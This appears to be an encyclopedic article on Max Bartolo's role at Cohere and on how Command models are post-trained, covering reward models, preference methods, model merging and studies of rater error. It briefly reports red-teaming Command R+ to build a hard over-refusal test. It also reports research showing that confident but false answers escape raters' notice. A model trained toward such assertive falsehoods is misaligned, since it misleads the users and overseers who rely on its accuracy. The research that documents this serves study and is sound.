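# Max Bartolo's work on the post-training and robustness of Cohere's Command models

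## Max Bartolo's role at Cohere and his credit for the Command models

Max Bartolo is a natural language processing researcher. At Cohere, a Canadian artificial intelligence company, he has led the team that builds Command, a family of large language models for business use. His published research deals largely with two linked problems, collecting human judgments of a model's answers and keeping a model reliable when its inputs are awkward or hostile.

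Cohere sells mainly to companies and public bodies. Its co-founder and chief executive, Aidan Gomez, came from Google Brain, where he co-wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, according to AI for Good's *Commissioner — Aidan Gomez*. Cohere (2026) described itself as a "security-first enterprise AI company" when it announced a deal with a Formula One team in March 2026. It has also courted governments that want an alternative to American and Chinese technology, a market called "sovereign AI". Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, treats Cohere's European expansion as part of the sovereign AI movement. In September 2026, Cohere announced an agreement with the German developer Aleph Alpha.

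### The Command family

Cohere released Command R in March 2024 and the larger Command R+ that spring, and updated both later in the year. Command R7B, a much smaller model, came out in December 2024. Command A followed in March 2025 with 111 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) covers both Command A and R7B and notes their similar architecture, so R7B belongs as much with Command A as with the R models, despite its name. Later in 2025 Cohere added Command A Reasoning, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

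Command A+ dates from May 2026. Cohere (2026) advertises the model as its "fastest, most powerful language model yet". A demonstration on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, accepts images as well as text.

Command A improved greatly on the R models, at least in programming. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, the refreshed Command R+ solved 54.4 percent at the first attempt, averaged over six programming languages, and Command A solved 76.2 percent. On a harder set, Less Basic Python Problems, the score doubled from 25.6 to 51.5 percent. Cohere ran these tests itself. Command A's results against other companies' models of early 2025 were more mixed. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 on competition mathematics (80.0 percent against 68.5 and 70.2) but trailed both on graduate-level science questions (50.8 against 53.6 and 59.1).

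Cohere itself emphasized cost and privacy. Command A runs on two Nvidia A100 or H100 chips, few enough that customers can keep the model and the documents it processes on their own premises. It also handles 23 languages. Cohere published the model's weights (its parameters) for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can examine the finished model, though they cannot repeat the training.

### How a Command model learns its job

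In pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next one. It becomes good at predicting text but is still a poor assistant, because it may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training is everything done afterwards to turn it into a model that follows instructions.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce good answers to prompts. Cohere counts only the model's errors on the answer, not the prompt, because the model doesn't need to write the user's messages.

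Good examples are limited in number, and for many requests people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Preference training uses these pairs to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones.

A reward model puts the same pairs to another use. It is a separate model that learns to score any answer as people would, so that training can continue on prompts no human has judged. Cohere's reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

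P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, a person is as likely to pick A as the other answer, and a one-point lead raises A's chance to about 73 percent. Cohere uses these scores for training, evaluation and data filtering.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model looks up documents and answers from them, usually with citations, so an employee can ask about a company's contracts or manuals and check the reply against the source. A preamble, or system prompt, is a set of standing instructions for a whole conversation. For one test of instruction-following, Cohere gave Command A a preamble that begins "You are in non-interactive mode" and forbids introductions and follow-up questions. A business would use a preamble to set a tone or format, or to keep the model off certain subjects.

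### The evidence for Bartolo's position

The clearest statement of Bartolo's role is in Meetup's *Max Bartolo*, the announcement of a talk he gave in London, which describes him as a researcher at Cohere "leading the Command modelling team". He previously did research at DeepMind, Facebook AI Research and the start-up Bloomsbury AI, and taught at University College London. The announcement also lists him as co-chair of a working group on data-centric machine learning research at MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its benchmarks.

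Bartolo's early work was on adversarial data collection, in which people write questions while using a model and try to find ones it gets wrong. The main study, "Beat the AI" (2020), applied this method to reading comprehension. He wrote it with Alastair Roberts, Johannes Welbl, Sebastian Riedel and Pontus Stenetorp, and it is listed on his dblp page, *Max Bartolo*. He later generated such questions by machine, and he shares a dataset of them, synQA, and three question-answering models on his Hugging Face profile, *Max Bartolo*.

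Speakers generally supply their own biographies, so the line about the modelling team is probably Bartolo's description of himself. That is no reason to doubt it, since he used it in public, before an audience that probably included people who knew the company. The talk took place no earlier than March 2025, when Command A was released, because the abstract lists innovations that "power Command A" among its topics. It was probably given that year, since the abstract treats Command A as the current model. The biography is therefore evidence of his role at roughly that time, not of who led the team in May 2026, when Command A+ came out. Bartolo's part in that model remains an open question.

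The title is also imprecise. "Modelling" at Cohere can include data, training runs and evaluation, and Bartolo was not the only senior person with the word in his title. Nick Jakobi, a former Google product manager with a doctorate in artificial intelligence, is Cohere's senior director of modelling strategy and operations, according to Product Management Festival's *Nick Jakobi*. Leading the Command modelling team was plainly a central job, but how decisions were divided between it and posts like Jakobi's is not on record.

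### One name among 228

Cohere posted the Command A report on 1 April 2025 and revised it two weeks later. Bartolo is one of its 228 authors. The author line on arXiv begins with "Team Cohere" and then lists the names alphabetically, which puts him sixteenth. A standard academic citation would name Aakanksha and Ahmadian only because they come first alphabetically, but a footnote on the report's first page asks readers to cite "Cohere (2025)" instead.

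The full list is in an appendix, in the same order, and assigns no roles. Some other developers separate core contributors from the rest in their reports, or name a lead for each area, but Cohere did neither. The short acknowledgements that follow name five people and credit a team of internal annotators and model trainers without naming its members. The list also mixes people who do very different kinds of work, including Gomez, the chief executive, and Jakobi.

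An entry in such a list shows that Cohere counted Bartolo among the people who made the models in the report, but not whether he designed a training method, ran the experiments, managed that work or reviewed the results. Guessing his role is even riskier because of how Cohere divided the work. *Command A* describes separate expert models for code, safety, RAG, mathematics, multilingual use and general long-context work, which contributors developed in parallel before Cohere merged them into one model. An author might have worked on only one of the six.

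The report's citations are a better guide to who developed particular methods than its author list. The report cites a paper led by Eugene Choi for the self-refinement method and one led by Yannis Flet-Berliac for the main reinforcement learning method, and both are among its 228 authors. Bartolo's closest link of this kind is to reward models. His page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, lists "Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques" (2025), by Zihuiwen Ye, Fraser David Greenlee, Bartolo and three other Command A authors (Phil Blunsom, Jon Ander Campos and Matthias Gallé). The paper shows that he worked on reward models with Cohere colleagues around the time of Command A, but not that Command A's own reward model learned from critiques.

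The biography and the author list indicate fairly clearly that Bartolo was responsible for Command A as the leader of a team. Neither source links him to a specific technique.

### The thinner record on Command R and R+

Command R and Command R+ have no counterpart to the Command A report, which covers them mostly through scores for their refreshed versions, included for comparison with the newer model. To test whether Command A refuses harmless requests, Cohere also used a set of prompts it had built by red-teaming the refreshed Command R+, which means attacking the model on purpose to find its failures. Cohere points out that this test, built from the older model's weaknesses, is deliberately hard. Its reuse gives some indication of how the company worked from one generation to the next, but doesn't show who did the work.

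Bartolo's connection with Command R and R+ is inferred. He led a team named after the whole Command family, but his biography doesn't say when he started, and he may have taken over after the R models were finished. His publications show that he was at least close to the work. "Human Feedback is not Gold Standard", which examines what people's ratings of model answers leave out, appeared in September 2023, about six months before Command R. He wrote it with Tom Hosking and Phil Blunsom, who are both also on the Command A list. He probably had some part in Command R and R+, but this evidence doesn't justify crediting him with their post-training or that of the 2024 refreshes.

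### The London talk and the podcast interview

Bartolo has given two public accounts directly relevant to the Command models. One is the London talk, "From Pretraining to Post-Training: Building Robust Enterprise-Ready Large Language Models", a forty-minute lecture that filled its venue. According to the abstract on Meetup, he would begin with pre-training and how procedural knowledge (knowledge of how to do something, as opposed to facts) contributes to reasoning. He would then discuss robustness and the difficulty of using human feedback well, and finish with self-refinement and merging in Command A.

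The reading list for the talk largely reflects his interests. It includes the 2023 paper on feedback, his work on machine-generated adversarial questions, a study of procedural knowledge, a method for finding tokens that hardly appeared in a model's training data, and PRISM, a dataset about what people in different places want from language models.

The other account is an 83-minute interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, released on 18 March 2025, the same month as Command A and two weeks before Cohere posted the technical report. The episode's outline, in Metacast's *Reasoning, Robustness, and Human Feedback in AI* (2025), shows that the conversation was mostly about research. About eighteen minutes cover the limits of human feedback, the difficulty of human evaluation, and the influence of culture and demographics on models. Another nine cover adversarial examples and robustness.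 The chapter on Cohere's model development process lasts about five minutes and is next to a discussion of quantization, which means storing a model's parameters with less numerical precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

The interview also covers Dynabench, a platform for benchmarks that change as models improve. It closes with the trade-offs of longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and the problems business users still face.

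## How human ratings become training data, and where they mislead

Cohere taught Command A to follow instructions largely with answers that people had rated and sometimes rewritten. Bartolo's research on the weaknesses of such ratings is useful for evaluating Cohere's method.

### The rating and rewriting loop

Cohere starts with machine-written prompts, mostly about business tasks. For each prompt, a model writes two answers at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, so the answers usually differ. A human annotator rates both. If one answer is better but still falls short of the top rating, the annotator improves it. Repeating these steps turn by turn produces whole conversations.

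The rewrites become the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Any two answers to the same prompt, including rewrites, form a preference pair as long as their ratings differ.

In an invented example that assumes a five-point scale, the prompt asks for a summary of a supplier contract. Answer A leaves out the termination terms, and the annotator gives it a 2. Answer B is complete but wordy, and gets a 4. The annotator then tightens B into C, which counts as better than both. This gives Cohere one SFT example (the prompt with C) and three preference pairs: C over B, C over A, and B over A. If B had earned a 5, the annotator would not have rewritten it, and there would be only one pair.

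This produces a lot of training data from one person's work, but it also multiplies that person's mistakes. If B gives the wrong notice period and the annotator doesn't notice, C will probably repeat it. The wrong figure will then be in the SFT example and in the winning answer of all three pairs. According to *Command A*, the same pairs train both the language model and the reward model, so the mistake can also distort how the reward model scores later answers.

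### A precedent in reading comprehension

When Cohere describes this mix of machine-written prompts, human annotation and filtering, it cites *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), which Bartolo wrote mostly while he was an intern at Facebook AI Research. He and his colleagues wanted to produce adversarial questions more cheaply. The questions in "Beat the AI" were good training data, but people had to write each one, which took time and money.

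The 2021 team trained a question generator on those human-written questions and 10,000 ordinary ones from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset. Their system took a passage from Wikipedia, picked out phrases that looked like possible answers, and wrote a question for each.

In small manual checks, 7 to 30 percent of the questions didn't fit their answers, depending on the generator's training data. The researchers therefore had six question-answering models answer each question. If at least five gave the intended answer, the question stayed as it was. If at least two agreed on a different answer, that became the new label. They threw out questions on which no two models agreed.

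They then trained a reading model on 314,811 of the surviving synthetic questions, followed by the human-written ones, and paid crowdworkers to try to fool it. Workers earned 20 cents per question, plus 50 cents for each valid question the model got wrong. Workers fooled this model 8.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 17.6 percent for a model trained only on human-written questions. When another 1.5 million synthetic questions were added, the rate rose to 12.3 percent. Synthetic questions alone were a poor substitute for human adversarial ones on the harder tests.

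Command A's training keeps the same division of labour, in which machines supply volume and variety, people supply judgment, and filters remove some of the bad material. Filtering was easier in 2021 because every correct answer was a phrase in the passage, and agreement among six models was fairly good evidence that they had found it. There is no single correct summary or business email, so Cohere depends much more on its raters. The citation connects Bartolo's research to a specific step in Command A's training, though it doesn't show that he designed that step.

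### How the reward model learns to score

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-point lead gives answer A about an 88 percent chance of being preferred. During training, Cohere compares this predicted probability, p, with a label, t, which states how likely A is to be the better answer:

loss = −t ln(p) − (1 − t) ln(1 − p)

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss. When the label is 1, the loss is 0.13 if p is 0.88, but 2.13 if the reward model ranks the answers in the wrong order and p is 0.12.

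Cohere mostly avoids labels of exactly 1. A "gold-standard" pair gets 0.999, which makes the ideal lead about 6.9 points, and a gold-standard tie gets 0.5, which makes it zero. Other labels can reflect how strongly a person preferred one answer, so a slight preference pushes the scores less far apart than a strong one.

Cohere found that reward models memorised their training pairs, and performance collapsed when it trained on the same data a second time. A model that memorises which answer won can reduce its loss without improving at scoring new answers. Cohere settled on two stages with different data. It first made a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality samples, labelled by an ensemble (a group of reward models whose judgments it combined). It then used about 350,000 high-quality samples, with much smaller batches and a peak learning rate less than a tenth as high. The large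 dataset presumably taught the model broad preferences, and the small one made small corrections.

Some of the high-quality labels also came from ensembles of models. Where these contradicted the human annotation, Cohere moved the pair to the lower-quality stage. This is a sensible way to handle careless ratings, but it is less useful against a bias that raters and models share. The models learned from human preferences, so they may agree with the raters on such pairs.

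The finished reward model scored 92.7 percent on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The score is essentially the share of pairs in which the model rates the better answer higher, so guessing would score about 50 percent. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) lists results for two leading reward models from October 2024, which come to about 93 and 94 percent on a simple average of the benchmark's four parts. Cohere's model was therefore close to the best of a few months earlier. It scored only 72.3 percent on a second benchmark, RMB, so its accuracy depends heavily on the kind of pair.

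### Choosing new data in rounds

A working reward model lets Cohere collect training data without a new human rating for every answer. Recent checkpoints (saved versions of Command A) answer the synthetic prompts under varied conditions, including different temperatures. The reward model scores these answers alongside human-written ones, and Cohere uses the scores to choose SFT examples and build preference pairs. It retrains the models on this data, generates new answers with the new checkpoints, and repeats the process. Cohere also updates the reward models by training them on the latest checkpoints. It keeps human-written answers in the data for prompts the models still handle badly.

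Cohere used a similar selection method for multilingual training, collecting answers from all its expert models and keeping the one with the highest score. In human evaluations, some of these answers were as good as or better than the human-written reference answers in multilingual datasets.

Repeated rounds of selection can also amplify a flaw. If the reward model scores answers slightly too high for a confident tone, confident answers win more often, the next checkpoint writes more of them, and the next round selects from those answers.

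### Confident answers and missed errors

Tone is a particular concern. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) first examined what a single quality rating measures. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts from 1 to 5 by their own standards. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, refusal of a reasonable request and false statements. The texts included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They came from four models, two of them early versions of Command, and from existing human-written references.

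Six of the ten error types had a measurable effect on the quality ratings. Refusals did the most damage. Factual errors, and statements that misrepresented the source text, lowered ratings much less, so an answer could be wrong and still do well. (The other four types included harmful content and bad grammar, which were too rare in these answers to have much effect.)

The researchers then varied the tone. Hidden preambles told the models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 of the resulting answers. Because a preamble might change how many errors an answer really contained, the three authors also checked a subset of 300 themselves. These are the shares of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

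| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors of the three but looked the most accurate. Crowdworkers reported errors in cautious answers at more than half the rate the authors did, but in assertive answers at less than a tenth of the authors' rate. They missed these errors even though they were instructed to check facts with Google or Wikipedia.

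The authors' figures are rough. If they divided the 300 answers evenly among the five styles, each style had about 60, with roughly 15 errors in the assertive group and fewer than 10 in the cautious one. The authors also knew what they were testing and don't claim to be strictly unbiased. Still, the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain.

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality also rose together, with a correlation of 0.68. Part of this correlation may be harmless, since good answers may simply sound more confident. More worryingly, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call the evidence that such training increases assertiveness preliminary, because the models also differed in other ways.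 The finding is still relevant to Command A, because its final polishing includes reinforcement learning on human preferences, which Command 52B's training did not.

### Raters who disagree

Better checking would catch missed factual errors, but on other questions raters can disagree without anyone being wrong. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied such differences in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, for which they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then talked with language models about subjects of their choice, some deliberately controversial. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a sliding scale. Bartolo advised on the analysis and helped with manual annotation, according to the paper's statement of contributions.

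The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, and one Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did very well on controversial subjects but not in open-ended conversation, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Even random groups of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings.

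No model was the first choice of a majority of participants. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45 percent chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared beside three others, compared with 25 percent if participants had chosen at random.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. When only men chose, women and non-binary people tended to get a model they liked less. A panel of 100 white Americans did slightly better than a representative panel for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white.

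These results probably overstate the disagreement Cohere faces. The study encouraged people to discuss abortion, religion and war, and opinions about a contract summary are likely to vary less. Participants also largely agreed that answers should be factual, rating the importance of this and similar qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were far more divided on whether a model should share their values, which averaged 54.

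### Written critiques as a partial remedy

Bartolo also worked on a way to make reward models rely less on an answer's surface features. Ye and colleagues had a language model write a short critique of the helpfulness and correctness of each answer in a preference pair. They then trained the reward model on the answers with their critiques attached. At test time, the same language model wrote critiques of the new answers.

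When training started from an unfinished "base" version of Command R and used 5,000 pairs, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions was 71.8 percent without critiques, 81.4 percent with critiques by Command R+, and 85.3 percent with critiques by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Overall, 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques beat 200,000 pairs without any, so the authors estimate that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary pairs. By the same estimate, a critique by Command R+ was worth about 18.

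The benefit mostly disappeared when the researchers started from the finished Command R, which had already learned from a lot of preference data. Reasoning accuracy fell from 90.3 to 87.1 percent with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques and to 72.8 percent with Command R+'s. Critiques still helped on one part of RewardBench, which contains trick questions whose worse answer is superficially appealing, much like the confident errors that crowdworkers missed. On these questions, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy from 73.9 to 82.5 percent, and Command R+'s raised it to 77.0 percent.

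Critiques can be wrong, and weak models write bad ones. Ye and colleagues also did not use the reward model to train a language model, so they could not show that users would get more accurate answers.

### How far Cohere's safeguards go

Cohere knew about these problems. *Command A* cites both the Hosking study and PRISM when discussing the limits of human assessment, though in its chapter on test results rather than in its description of how Cohere collected the training data. According to Metacast, the reference list for Bartolo's podcast interview also includes both papers, with timestamps at 16 and 27 minutes.

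Automatic checks are the strongest safeguard, because a confident tone can't influence them. For code, Cohere runs each program against at least four tests and bases part of the reward on the share it passes. For mathematics, it checks whether the solution is right. Cohere found that correctness mattered more in preference training than in SFT, where a few wrong solutions did little harm. A wrong label in a preference pair teaches the model to prefer the bad answer. But no automatic check exists for most of the writing and summarizing that business customers want.

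Hosking and colleagues recommend having several trained annotators rate each answer. Cohere follows this advice in part. For tasks in which the model uses tools, specially trained staff review every human-written SFT example more than once, and a majority of at least three annotators decides each preference. Cohere mentions no such vote for the general instruction loop. In the earlier preference data that Ye and colleagues used, a single person judged each pair and called the winner only "slightly better" in 86.6 percent of cases, a difference so small that tone could easily decide the result.

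Voting also has a limit, because it helps only when individual raters are right more often than wrong, and crowdworkers facing confident falsehoods apparently were not. If each of three independent raters misses a certain error 20 percent of the time, the majority misses it about 10 percent of the time. But if each misses it 80 percent of the time, the majority misses it about 90 percent of the time. Training raters should help more than voting, especially if they have time to look things up. Cohere doesn't say how many factual errors its trained raters miss, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

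Cohere also uses language models as judges, for example to check synthetic examples of tool use. In one comparison of how safe different answers were, a panel of these judges agreed with people 77.7 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55. Like human raters, these judges can make mistakes, and *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also deals with this problem.

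None of these measures does much about the disagreements in PRISM. A majority vote hides the minority's view, and training raters to a common standard is designed to make them agree. This may be the right choice for a company that sells to other companies, since customers want consistent answers and can adjust the tone with a preamble. But the reward model then learns the preferences of people whom Cohere chose and trained, which may differ from those of the employees who use Command A.

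## Preference training and merging in Command A

Cohere used its preference pairs and reward scores at several points in Command A's post-training, which *Command A* divides into six stages:

1. Instruct model: Cohere trains the pre-trained model to follow general instructions.
2. SFT experts: six copies of the instruct model receive further SFT, each in one area, such as code or safety.
3. First merge: Cohere averages the experts' parameters to make a single model, which it calls a "soup".
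4. Preference and reinforcement learning experts: six copies of the soup train further, again one per area. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes likelier to write the kind that scores well.
5. Second merge: Cohere averages the new experts.
6. Polishing: Cohere repairs damage from merging and fits the model's tone and style to human preferences.

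Developers more often train one model in sequence on changing mixtures of data. The programme for Bartolo's London talk included self-refinement and merging, but he did not co-write the paper that introduced the self-refinement method. In his own research on preference training, he studies how it changes the probabilities of a model's answers.

### Learning to revise an answer

A common way to learn from preference pairs is Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before, the reference model. An answer's log-ratio is the natural logarithm of its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference, so a positive log-ratio means that training has made the answer likelier. For a preferred answer W and a rejected answer L:

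DPO loss = −ln σ(β × (log-ratio of W − log-ratio of L))

Here σ applies the Bradley–Terry formula to this weighted gap instead of a gap between reward scores. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

DPO teaches a model to write better first answers, but not to correct a poor one. Cohere's self-refinement method, Self-improving Robust Preference Optimisation (SRPO), trains both skills. It comes from Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, who define two policies, or ways of producing answers. The writer, π, produces a first answer y₁ from the prompt. The reviser, π†, sees the prompt and y₁ and produces a new answer, y₂. The objective is:

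min over π, max over π† of the average of [ P(y₂ preferred to y₁) − β KL(π†, π_ref) + β KL(π, π_ref) ]

The first term is the probability that people prefer the revision to the original. KL measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model, π_ref. Training adjusts the reviser to maximise the expression, so the second term penalises it for moving too far. Training adjusts the writer to minimise the expression, so the third term, with its plus sign, penalises the writer in the same way. The ideal writer produces answers that even a very good reviser can barely improve.

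In practice, one language model fills both roles, depending on whether its input includes a draft. Choi and colleagues also proved that the two roles don't need to be trained through a contest between models, because minimizing an ordinary loss on existing preference pairs leads to the same solution. The main part of that loss falls as W becomes more likely and L less likely, both as a first answer and as a revision of L.

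SRPO is called "robust" only in the sense that its ideal solution doesn't depend on which model wrote the answers in the preference data, or how often each kind of answer appears there. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers. C beats A 70 percent of the time and B 75 percent of the time, so C is the best choice. A beats B 99 percent of the time. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO, favours answers with a high average chance of beating the others in the data. If all three are equally common, C averages 65 percent and A about 60. But if 70 percent of the data is B, A's wins over B raise its average to 81 percent, while C's is only about 71. In the experiment, both IPO and DPO switched to A when B dominated the data, while SRPO still chose C.

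This kind of robustness does not protect against typing errors, hostile prompts or poor judgment by raters. If raters prefer confident but false answers, SRPO will train the reviser to produce them.

The main experiment used LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, and 93,000 preference pairs about summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with human-written ones. On news articles, which the training data did not include, SRPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 90 percent of the time after five revisions, 15 percent ahead of DPO. The gap was smaller on Reddit posts. Revising did not improve the DPO and IPO models' summaries. In one example, SRPO's first summary called a caffeine vitamin "pretty expensive", and its revision added the product's name and monthly cost. DPO's revision repeated its first summary word for word.

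A harder test used varied prompts and a newer Llama model. SRPO's first answers beat DPO's 53.7 percent of the time and IPO's 51.1 percent. After one revision, the figures rose to 67.5 and 57.5 percent. Further revisions made the answers worse. Most of SRPO's advantage in this test therefore came from revising, which takes extra computing time for every answer. Cohere describes the model's ability to revise its answers in its account of SRPO but doesn't say there whether Command A's benchmark scores rely on it.

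For the instruct model, Cohere tried SRPO, DPO, IPO and SLiC, and chose SRPO because it performed best across Cohere's evaluations. Cohere gives no scores for the comparison, so the size of SRPO's advantage is unknown.

### When likelier answers make a worse model

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the preferred answer W and the rejected answer L both start with a log-probability of −20, and training lowers W's to −25 and L's to −40, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20, while W becomes about 150 times less likely. Some developers, including Meta with Llama 3.1, add a term to the loss to keep preferred answers likely.

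In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024), Bartolo and four co-authors examined whether high likelihood is desirable. They trained two Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using six settings each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss (which stops pushing two answers apart once the gap is large enough). The two datasets were UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 62,600 training pairs, and a private set of more than 100,000. During training, the models answered 433 prompts. The researchers used a reward model to compare these answers with those of five competitors, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and converted each score difference into a probability of winning.

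The best models usually fell in the middle of the range, both in how likely they made preferred answers and in how unlikely they made rejected ones. Very large gaps between the two likelihoods often went with worse results, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 training steps. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the relationship between likelihood and win rate about 25 percent better than a straight line. Answer length didn't explain the pattern, since its correlation with likelihood was weak and could easily have been due to chance.

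Shi and colleagues attribute the result to diversity. A preferred answer is one of many good ones, and a model that gives its exact wording a very high probability has partly memorised it. Lowering that probability a little lets the model use other good wordings, which helps with new prompts, but going too far lets in words that people don't want. Memorisation also has a benefit, as models with higher likelihoods did better on two sets of factual questions. The best balance therefore depends on whether a customer mostly needs recalled facts or flexible writing.

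The study describes two signs that training has gone too far. In the first, probability initially spreads more evenly among the ten most likely next words, and performance improves. If probability then starts to concentrate again while preferred answers keep getting less likely, the model is increasingly favouring words other than those in the preferred answers. With DPO and IPO, this reversal often coincided with the peak in performance. The second sign, which appeared with the hinge loss, is a fall in the ten words' combined probability. The model then picks unlikely words more often and may switch languages mid-answer. A developer could monitor both signs to decide when to stop training.

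*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had already found that models of three sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, can get worse as DPO, IPO or SLiC training moves them further from their starting point. Shi and colleagues add a possible reason and a way to detect the problem. They show less clearly whether people would notice the difference, because a reward model judged every answer in their main comparison. Their study used Cohere's models, but *Command A* doesn't cite it, so it is unclear whether the warning signs influenced Command A's training.

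### Learning from the size of a reward

A preference pair records which answer is better. For code, Cohere often knows more than that, because a program that passes every test earns a reward of 1.0, one that passes a fifth of them earns 0.2, and an answer with no valid code earns −1.0. Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG) makes use of these differences. It first adjusts each reward:

adjusted reward = reward − β × log-ratio

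For two answers, the loss is the square of the difference between their adjusted rewards. (With more answers, it adds up the squares for all pairs and divides by the number of answers minus one.)

For example, two programs might have rewards of 1.0 and 0.2 and log-ratios of 0.5 and −0.5, with a β of 0.1. The adjusted rewards are 1.0 − 0.05 = 0.95 and 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. They differ by 0.70, so the loss is 0.70² = 0.49. Training has already made the better program more likely and the worse one less likely, but not by enough. The loss reaches zero when the log-ratios differ by 8, because 0.1 × 8 equals the difference in reward. Two programs with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would need a difference of only 1. CoPG therefore moves the log-ratios of two answers further apart when their rewards differ more.

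The answers can come from any source, so Cohere can train on a stored collection ("offline") or on answers the model has just written ("online"). Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem and on summarisation in *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (2024). They treated a learned reward model's scores as the truth, so those experiments don't show that people would prefer the results. *ShiQ* (2025) points out that CoPG needs at least two answers to each prompt and uses only a reward for the whole answer, not one for the step where a solution went wrong. According to *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), CoPG may also run less efficiently on common training software.

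Cohere chose a method for each expert:

| Expert | Method after the first merge | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Code | CoPG | Test results and preference pairs |
| Mathematics | CoPG | Human ratings, or correct and incorrect solutions |
| RAG and tool use | CoPG | Human preferences |
| Multilingual | DPO | Human and synthetic preferences |
| Safety | IPO with SFT | Preference pairs and safe example answers |
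| General long-context | Only SFT described | Synthetic questions about long documents |

Because reinforcement learning for code was unstable, Cohere started from a merged model instead of a single expert, mixed in SFT steps, and averaged the result with the starting model.

### Averaging the experts

Cohere merges experts by taking a weighted average of their parameters. For example, if only the code and safety experts are merged, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a parameter that is 0.30 in the code expert and 0.10 in the safety expert becomes 0.22. The merged model is the same size as a single expert, so it takes no more compute to run. Merging also lets each team choose its own data and settings.

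Cohere searched for the merging weights by hand. Raising an expert's weight usually improved the merged model in that expert's area, but the losses in other areas were hard to predict. When a merge was weak in an area, staff gave more weight to the experts in that area, then tried small variations around the best merge so far. More elaborate ways of combining parameters did not significantly improve the results.

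Some experts interfered with each other, which Cohere calls a collision. To find collisions, staff left out one expert at a time and checked whether the others' results improved. Small differences in the style or formatting of shared training data were enough to cause a collision, so Cohere gave every expert a little data from the other areas.

This is why consistency mattered more than each expert's peak score. The strongest mathematics models sometimes made the merged model worse. Cohere got better results when it chose mathematics models by first testing how well they merged with instruction-following models. Consistency also mattered for the special tokens that mark tool calls. Giving all the experts the same, probably cruder, parameters for these tokens from the start worked better than taking the parameters only from experts that had learned to use the tokens.

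Evaluation limited how many combinations Cohere could explore. Averaging parameters is quick, but Cohere then had to test each merged model, and it tracked about 500 metrics. With six weights that sum to 1, five can be chosen freely, and trying only three values for each of those five would produce 243 merges and more than 120,000 scores.

Merging lowered scores by 1.8 percent on average compared with the experts. The great majority of metrics stayed within 2.5 percent of the best expert's score, and some improved. Merging preserved RAG and general abilities best, and code worst. A short, gentle round of SFT after the merge returned many metrics to the expert's level or above.

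Averages can hide larger changes. On HumanEval, the code expert solved 77.5 percent of problems and the finished Command A 76.2 percent. But the score for JavaScript fell from 79.9 to 64.6 percent, while Java rose from 76.2 to 86.0. (These figures include the effects of polishing as well as merging.)

The 1.8 percent loss is relative to six separate specialists, which no customer would want to run side by side. It would be more useful to compare the merged model with one model trained on all the data using the same computing power, but Cohere doesn't report this comparison. The case for merging over conventional training is therefore mainly that it is convenient for a large organisation.

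### Polishing and its effect on human ratings

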